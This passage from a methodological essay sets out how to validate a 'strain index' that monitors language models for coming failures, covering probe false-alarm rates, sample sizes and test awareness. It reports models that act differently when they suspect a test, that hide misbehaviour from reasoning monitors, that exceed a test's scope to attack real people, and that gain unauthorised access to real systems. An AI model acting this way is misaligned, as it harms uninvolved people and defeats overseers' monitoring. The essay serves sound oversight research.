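| 90% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Over 97 per cent of the probe's alarms would be false, despite its AUROC of 0.979. The stricter threshold doesn't help, because it halves the false alarms but misses two-thirds of the failures the looser one catches.

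The same monitor would look reliable in a test that provokes failures. If blackmail occurred in 22 per cent of runs, as in Anthropic's scenario, and the monitor caught 90 per cent of those runs and falsely flagged 5 per cent of the others, about 84 per cent of its alarms would be real. Designers who report results from such a test should also calculate what share of alarms would be real at the failure rate they expect in use.

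A monitor that checks every step is more likely to raise a false alarm during a long task. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm. If the steps were independent, about 63 per cent of runs in which the model did nothing wrong would trigger at least one. Neighbouring steps are usually similar, so the real figure would probably be lower, but it can't be calculated from the per-step rate alone.

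Checking every alarm with a second monitor can remove most of the false ones. If the second monitor were as accurate as the first and made its errors independently, the two together would catch 81 failures and leave about 250 false alarms, so roughly a quarter of the remaining alarms would be real. The gain would be smaller with two indices that both include entropy, because they would tend to go wrong on the same runs. A probe followed by a monitor that reads the text might avoid this problem. Even without a second monitor, 55 false alarms for each real one may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a quick automatic review, but not if it restarts the run.

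### Monitors in use

Developers have a growing reason to look inside their models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. Monitors that read only a model's output and written reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

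One way to read activations is to translate them into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Better reconstruction requires a more informative description, but the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

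Unlike a strain score of 0.8, a description of this kind gives a reviewer something specific to check, such as whether the model believes it is being tested. Anthropic now uses tools that translate activations into text as the basis for monitors it runs in production, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

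## What study would establish or refute the validity of a strain index?

No published strain index has undergone all the tests that its name implies. A single study could run those tests on one index in six steps. Suppose the index's designers claim that hard work puts a language model into a temporary state of strain, and that this state causes the signals the index combines and makes later failures more likely. Each step can produce a result that counts against part of this claim.

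### An index fixed in advance

The designers publish their definition of strain, the signals, their scales and weights, and the alarm threshold before anyone knows the outcomes of the test runs. The definition has to separate strain from similar conditions. Pita recommends breaking a construct into components that detect it and components that distinguish it from similar ones, and testing each component separately. For strain, a detecting component might be extra errors on an unrelated task after hard work. A distinguishing component might be that the unrelated task is no harder than before, so difficulty cannot explain the errors.

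Researchers who choose a measure after seeing its results tend to overestimate the effect. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured how further training changes a model's tendencies, such as whether it declines resources it doesn't need. In a preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, harmful training lowered the share of good answers about declining resources by about 18 percentage points. Kaplan chose this behaviour for further study partly because of that drop, wrote new questions, and found a drop of 12 points. The first estimate was imprecise, so chance may explain the difference, but some shrinkage is normal when researchers follow up their largest effect.

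An index can fail before any model runs. Its designers can give several raters their definition of strain and 100 descriptions of runs, then ask which runs involve strain. If the raters agree little more than they would by chance, as happened with Kim's "collapse", the definition is too vague for later results to support the index.

### Graded demand

Next, the researchers vary how much the model has to do and keep everything else the same. Kutomanov's replacement rules suit this well. Every prompt could contain 40 lines, of which 5, 10, 20 or 40 are active rules and the rest are neutral sentences of the same length. The researchers fix the text to copy, the number of words to replace, the sampling settings and the limit on reasoning. The index should rise with the number of active rules.

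Kaplan used a similar design. Each training set had 6,000 medical questions, and only the share of subtly harmful answers varied. Kaplan also trained one copy of the model on correct answers alone as a control. In Qwen3.5-9B, one of the two models tested, this control training did not worsen behaviour, but it moved the activation-based reading for power-seeking about twice as far as adding harmful answers then did. Most of the change in the reading therefore came from the further training itself.

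A strain study needs a control of the same kind, in which the researchers replace neutral sentences with other neutral sentences. If the index changes as much as it does for 35 extra rules, it is responding to any change in the prompt. The researchers also need to check that the neutral text doesn't itself affect the answers. When Kaplan filled a model's reasoning with a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, most of the model's answers were about the trip, so Kaplan had to restart the experiment with meaningless filler.

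The researchers should also run each condition twice to see how much the index varies when nothing has changed. The smallest change a study can detect with 80 per cent power is about 2.8 standard errors. If the standard error is 0.02, that is a rise of about 0.06 in the index. A flat result would then be strong evidence against a predicted rise of 0.20, but almost no evidence against a predicted rise of 0.03.

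### Strain, difficulty and uncertainty in one table

An index that rises with demand might still measure difficulty or uncertainty rather than strain. The study can test this with Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod table, which compares measurements of several constructs, each taken with several methods on the same runs. This study uses three constructs and three methods.

| | Activations | Output | Behaviour |
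|---|---|---|---|
| Strain | The index | A text reader's rating of strain | Extra errors on a short standard task inserted into the run |
| Difficulty | A difficulty probe | A text reader's rating of difficulty | Share of fresh attempts at the task that fail |
| Uncertainty | An uncertainty probe | A text reader's rating of uncertainty | Disagreement among repeated answers |

The text reader is a separate language model that sees only the transcript. An index that combines activations with entropy or features of the text would belong in two columns, so its designers should score its activation signals separately for this step.

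The full table has 36 correlations between different measures. The next table leaves out the text reader to keep the example small, and all its figures are invented. The figures in brackets are each measure's correlation with itself when the researchers repeat it.

| Measure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Strain index | (0.90) | | | | | |
| 2. Difficulty probe | 0.58 | (0.88) | | | | |
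| 3. Uncertainty probe | 0.66 | 0.55 | (0.91) | | | |
| 4. Errors on the standard task (strain) | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.22 | (0.50) | | |
| 5. Failed fresh attempts (difficulty) | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.40 | (0.80) | |
| 6. Disagreement among answers (uncertainty) | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.45 | (0.78) |

Difficulty and uncertainty both pass, because the two measures of each correlate more strongly with each other than with anything else. The correlation is 0.64 between the difficulty probe and failed fresh attempts, and 0.70 between the two measures of uncertainty.

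The strain index correlates only 0.30 with errors on the standard task, the behavioural measure of strain. It correlates more strongly with the behavioural measures of difficulty (0.42) and uncertainty (0.38), and most strongly with the uncertainty probe (0.66). On these figures, the index mostly measures uncertainty, with some difficulty mixed in.

The index still agrees better with difficulty than with strain after correcting for noise in the measures. The standard task is noisy, since it correlates only 0.50 with itself. The usual correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' self-correlations. This raises the index's correlation with strain from 0.30 to 0.30/√(0.90 × 0.50), or about 0.45, and its correlation with failed attempts to about 0.49.

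A valid index can correlate with difficulty, because hard tasks presumably cause strain. But it should correlate more strongly with other measures of strain than with measures of anything else, including difficulty.

### Unseen model families

The designers then apply the index to models from families they did not use in developing it, because a measure may not transfer from one model to another. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a transcript came from a test or from real use, and found that questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another. Using the same set of questions for every model lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08, so they used a fifth of the transcripts to choose up to five questions for each model, then scored the model on all the transcripts.

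A strain index should be tested twice on a new model family, once unchanged and once after its designers have had the chance to rescale the signals using successful runs, with the weights and directions fixed. If the index works only after rescaling, a company cannot use a single threshold for all its models. This is a problem of measurement invariance, but it does not by itself refute the index's validity. If the index works only after its designers relearn the weights from each family's failures, they have a method for building failure detectors rather than a measure of one property. A signal that changes direction between families is strong evidence against a common state.

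Researchers should also avoid mixing model families in one comparison. In *EvalDetectBench*, which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25 per cent of the variance in scores that should not have depended on it. If most failed runs came from one family and most successful runs from another, an index that measured a family's style rather than strain would seem to predict failure.

### Forecasts of later failures

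For the forecasting step, the researchers record the index during the first two hours of each run and count only failures that begin later. People or automatic checks then label the outcomes without access to the index. In the database migration, an automatic check could compare every customer record before and after, while people look for changed tests and false reports.

The failure labels also need checking. AISI revised an automatic monitor for cheating several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on ones people had found by hand. It then reported the results as lower bounds. In one check in Kaplan's study, a language model labelled every correct medical answer as safe but recognised only 77 per cent of the harmful answers. If the labels miss subtle failures, an index can look accurate because it was tested only on blatant ones.

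The researchers also need a rule for labelling behaviour when a model believes the situation is not real. During an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real, uninvolved people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. They recommend still treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. Labellers should do the same, because otherwise a model's own justification would determine how its behaviour is labelled.

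The researchers then test whether the index adds anything to four simpler measures: the number of tokens so far, average entropy, a single probe, and a monitor that reads the text. On half the runs, they fit one forecast that uses only these four and another that also uses the index. They compare the two forecasts on the other half. If adding the index improves the forecast by less than the margin the designers set at the beginning, the index has no useful incremental validity.

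### Moving the supposed state

The final step tests causation. Without using the index's formula, the researchers look for a direction in the activations that separates hard from easy work of the same length. They steer the model both ways along this direction and, as a control, along a random direction of the same size. If the direction they found represents strain, the signals, the errors on the standard task and the later failures should all rise and fall together.

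Steering can produce some of this trivially, because adding anything to the activations tends to change how far they have drifted. It is therefore better to measure the signals and failures over the text that follows once steering has stopped. The study should also include the history and recovery tests discussed earlier, because they can change the supposed strain without steering.

If steering raises failures but leaves the signals flat, the signals do not track the state that matters. If it moves the signals but not the failures, the result is harder to interpret. Kaplan found that when three-quarters of Qwen's training answers were harmful, the power-seeking reading had moved 71 per cent of the way to its value under fully harmful training. The model's answers showed no detectable change with reasoning switched on, but the share of good answers was 30 points lower with it switched off.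 Steering might likewise produce strain that affects a model's answers only when reasoning is off, so the researchers should test both settings. If failures stay the same in both, the claim that strain causes them is doubtful.

### How many failures the study needs

Suppose the designers expect the alarm to catch 90 per cent of failures, and they want to estimate this figure to within ten percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. The usual formula gives the number of failures they need:

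$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.90 \times 0.10}{0.10^2} \approx 35$$

If one run in a thousand fails, researchers would need about 35,000 transcripts on average to collect 35 failures, and about 46,000 to be 95 per cent sure of collecting at least that many. The formula is rough for so few cases. If the alarm caught 32 of 35 failures, a more accurate method would put its detection rate between 78 and 97 per cent. Halving the margin of error to five percentage points would take about 139 failures.

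Comparing the index with a baseline also requires more failures. Suppose the index catches 90 per cent of failures and a text-reading monitor catches 80 per cent, with 14 per cent caught only by the index and 4 per cent only by the monitor. The study would then need about 140 failures to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

The number of transcripts depends mostly on how common the failure is. The first and last two rows below use figures from Anthropic.

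| Setting | Failures found | Runs needed for 35 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's cybersecurity test | 9 in 43 | About 170 |
| The invented example | 1 in 1,000 | 35,000 |
| Cybersecurity tests with possible internet access | 3 in about 141,000 | About 1.6 million |
| A much wider search | 4 in about 481 million | About 4.2 billion |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the first figure, for runs in which the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people or organisations. The other two come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers cases where Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The wider search included a great many transcripts in which no such incident could have happened, so its rate is a poor guide to the risk in any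 one setting. The rate does show that a study of severe failures in ordinary use may be infeasible.

These calculations assume that failures are independent, but failures in 43 runs of one challenge can't be treated that way because they may share a cause. In Kaplan's data, using six paraphrases of each question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. A threefold increase would raise the number of failures needed from 35 to about 105. Running many different tasks a few times each is therefore more informative than running one task many times.

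Researchers are unlikely to read all 35,000 transcripts, so they need a separate way of finding failures, plus a random sample of the runs that nothing flagged. If they checked only the transcripts that the index flags, they would never count the failures it misses, and it would appear to catch every one.

### Substitutes for rare failures

Researchers can save time by inducing failures, for example by setting an impossible task, threatening the model with replacement, or searching for prompts that make it misbehave. But the results then don't show how often an alarm would be right in ordinary use. The index may also detect the threat itself, so researchers still have to compare failed and successful runs of the same scenario.

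Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out two further problems with searching for failures. A search may find failures too unusual to occur in practice, and it may miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

They propose a method that estimates rare risks from ordinary samples. For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model produces the bad behaviour, even if it usually does not. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches, their formula amounts to

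$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.1 per cent, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 per cent. The left-hand side falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 should have a failure probability of about 4.6 per cent, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13 per cent.

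When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast misaligned choices, such as seeking power, but only on artificial multiple-choice questions. The larger samples were at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller ones, and both came from the same source, so the method has not been tested on prompts of a different kind from those used to make the forecast.

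The method forecasts how bad the worst cases will be, not which run will fail, so it cannot replace a test of an index. But its central idea can reduce the compute such a test needs. The researchers could save a migration after two hours and resume it 100 times from that point. The share of continuations that fail is a graded outcome, and a valid index should be higher at points where more of them fail. This helps when the risk is concentrated in a few situations. If every saved point has a failure probability of one in a thousand, 100 continuations will usually contain no failures. Resuming long runs also takes a lot of compute and requires a database that the researchers can restore each time.

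### Models that recognise a test

Most of these steps use artificial tasks, and models increasingly notice this. In one test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model that considers this possibility may not believe it or act on it. But when asked, models can tell tests from real use fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89 across the 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a model because it mentioned being tested so often.

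A model's recognition that it is being tested can change the outcome that the index is supposed to forecast. A blog post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. The post calls these results tentative.

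A model's ability to recognise tests could make a worthless index look valid. Suppose a model thinks it is being tested in half of 1,000 runs, and cheats in 7 per cent of those and 34 per cent of the others. It would cheat 35 times in the first group and 170 times in the second. An index that only detected whether the model suspected a test would then predict cheating with an AUROC of about 0.71. In ordinary use, where the model never suspected a test, the AUROC would be 0.5.

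The researchers should therefore estimate whether the model recognised the test in each run, and report the index's accuracy separately for runs with and without recognition. They can also steer the model against recognition, as in the Anthropic experiment described earlier, and include transcripts from real use. They need to measure how recognition changes behaviour as well as how often it occurs. Anthropic's reviewers judged that recognition had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for earlier models. As cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

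Recognizing a test does not always distort the result. Kaplan's questions looked very much like tests, but across 30 of them, the most test-like did not show larger or smaller changes than the others.

### Training and selection on the score

A study can validate an index only for models that nobody has trained or chosen to score well on it. Once developers reward a low score, a model can lower its score by having less strain or by changing something else that affects the signals, and the reward does not distinguish between the two. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less informative when people use it as a target. Kaplan cites an experiment in which researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor caught misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The model kept misbehaving, but its reasoning looked innocent.

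Selecting models by their score has a similar effect, even if none was trained on it. Suppose a company picks the lowest-scoring of 20 candidate models, and only half of the variation in their scores comes from strain. On average, the chosen model's advantage in strain will be only half its advantage in score. The rest of the score advantage comes from chance or some unrelated property, such as a tendency to write short answers.

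The simplest protection is to keep the score out of training and model selection. If developers use it for either purpose, its earlier validation no longer applies, and they need to repeat at least the forecasting and intervention steps with outcomes not used in training.

### Recent protocols for similar measures

Other researchers have proposed parts of this design for different constructs. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines studies that use distances between numerical representations of texts to measure novelty, creativity or bias. It argues that these distances also reflect topic, style and authorship, and it proposes tests of discriminant, incremental and predictive validity. The same tests apply to the drift signal in the Fatigue Index, which is also a distance between representations. The study also needs an intervention, because these tests would not show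 that drift responds to a state of strain.

The most similar protocol is for studying consciousness, which is even harder to define than strain. In *Triangulating Evidence for Machine Consciousness Claims*, Hughes and Nguyen (2026) assess properties that are relevant according to theories of consciousness, such as whether a model monitors itself. They do not claim to measure conscious experience. They combine evidence from behaviour, internal mechanisms and interventions, and check whether the model's style makes people see consciousness in it.

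In a trial, GPT-5.2 Pro gave consistent answers to differently worded versions of three questions, for an overall behavioural score of 0.80 out of 1. Asking it to play a fully conscious being changed the score by only 0.01, within the limit of 0.05 that Hughes and Nguyen had set in advance. But the model failed all four intervention tests, one of which checked whether its description of itself followed the framing of the prompt. In three of the tests, the scores shifted or reversed enough to meet a separate criterion for a misleading measure. Measuring only the behavioural score would have led to the wrong conclusion about how stable that score was.

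The trial was small, and GPT-5.2 Pro graded its own answers, which Hughes and Nguyen acknowledge as a limitation. Their most useful rule for strain is that the protocol allows no overall estimate without a study of human observers. They had not done that study, or studied the model's internal mechanisms, and under this rule they gave no overall estimate. Designers of a strain index could similarly report "a score that predicts repetition" until they have evidence that it measures strain.

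### An alarm or a measure of strain

The company running the migration may only want a useful alarm. It can then skip several of the steps.

| Step | For a useful alarm | For a measure of strain |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the index in advance | Signals, weights and threshold | The definition and its predictions as well |
| Vary demand | Not needed | Needed |
| Compare strain, difficulty and uncertainty | Not needed | Needed |
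| Test unseen model families | Only those the company will use | Needed for a claim about language models in general |
| Forecast failures against baselines | Needed, on the company's own tasks | Needed if the theory says that strain causes failures |
| Intervene on the state | Not needed | Needed |

The intervention matters most for Borsboom's causal account. Designers who treat strain as formative would instead have to show, as in the earlier test, that one set of relative weights suits every outcome.

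An accurate forecast helps only if engineers act on it sensibly, so an index used as an alarm needs a further test that a measure of strain does not. The company could show the score to the engineers in a random half of its migrations, hide it in the rest, and compare lost records, discarded work and hours of review. If 4 per cent of migrations now end in serious damage and the company hopes to halve that rate, it would need about 1,140 migrations in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. If an index passed this trial but failed the comparison with difficulty and uncertainty, the company would have good reason to keep it as an alarm but not to call it a measure of strain.
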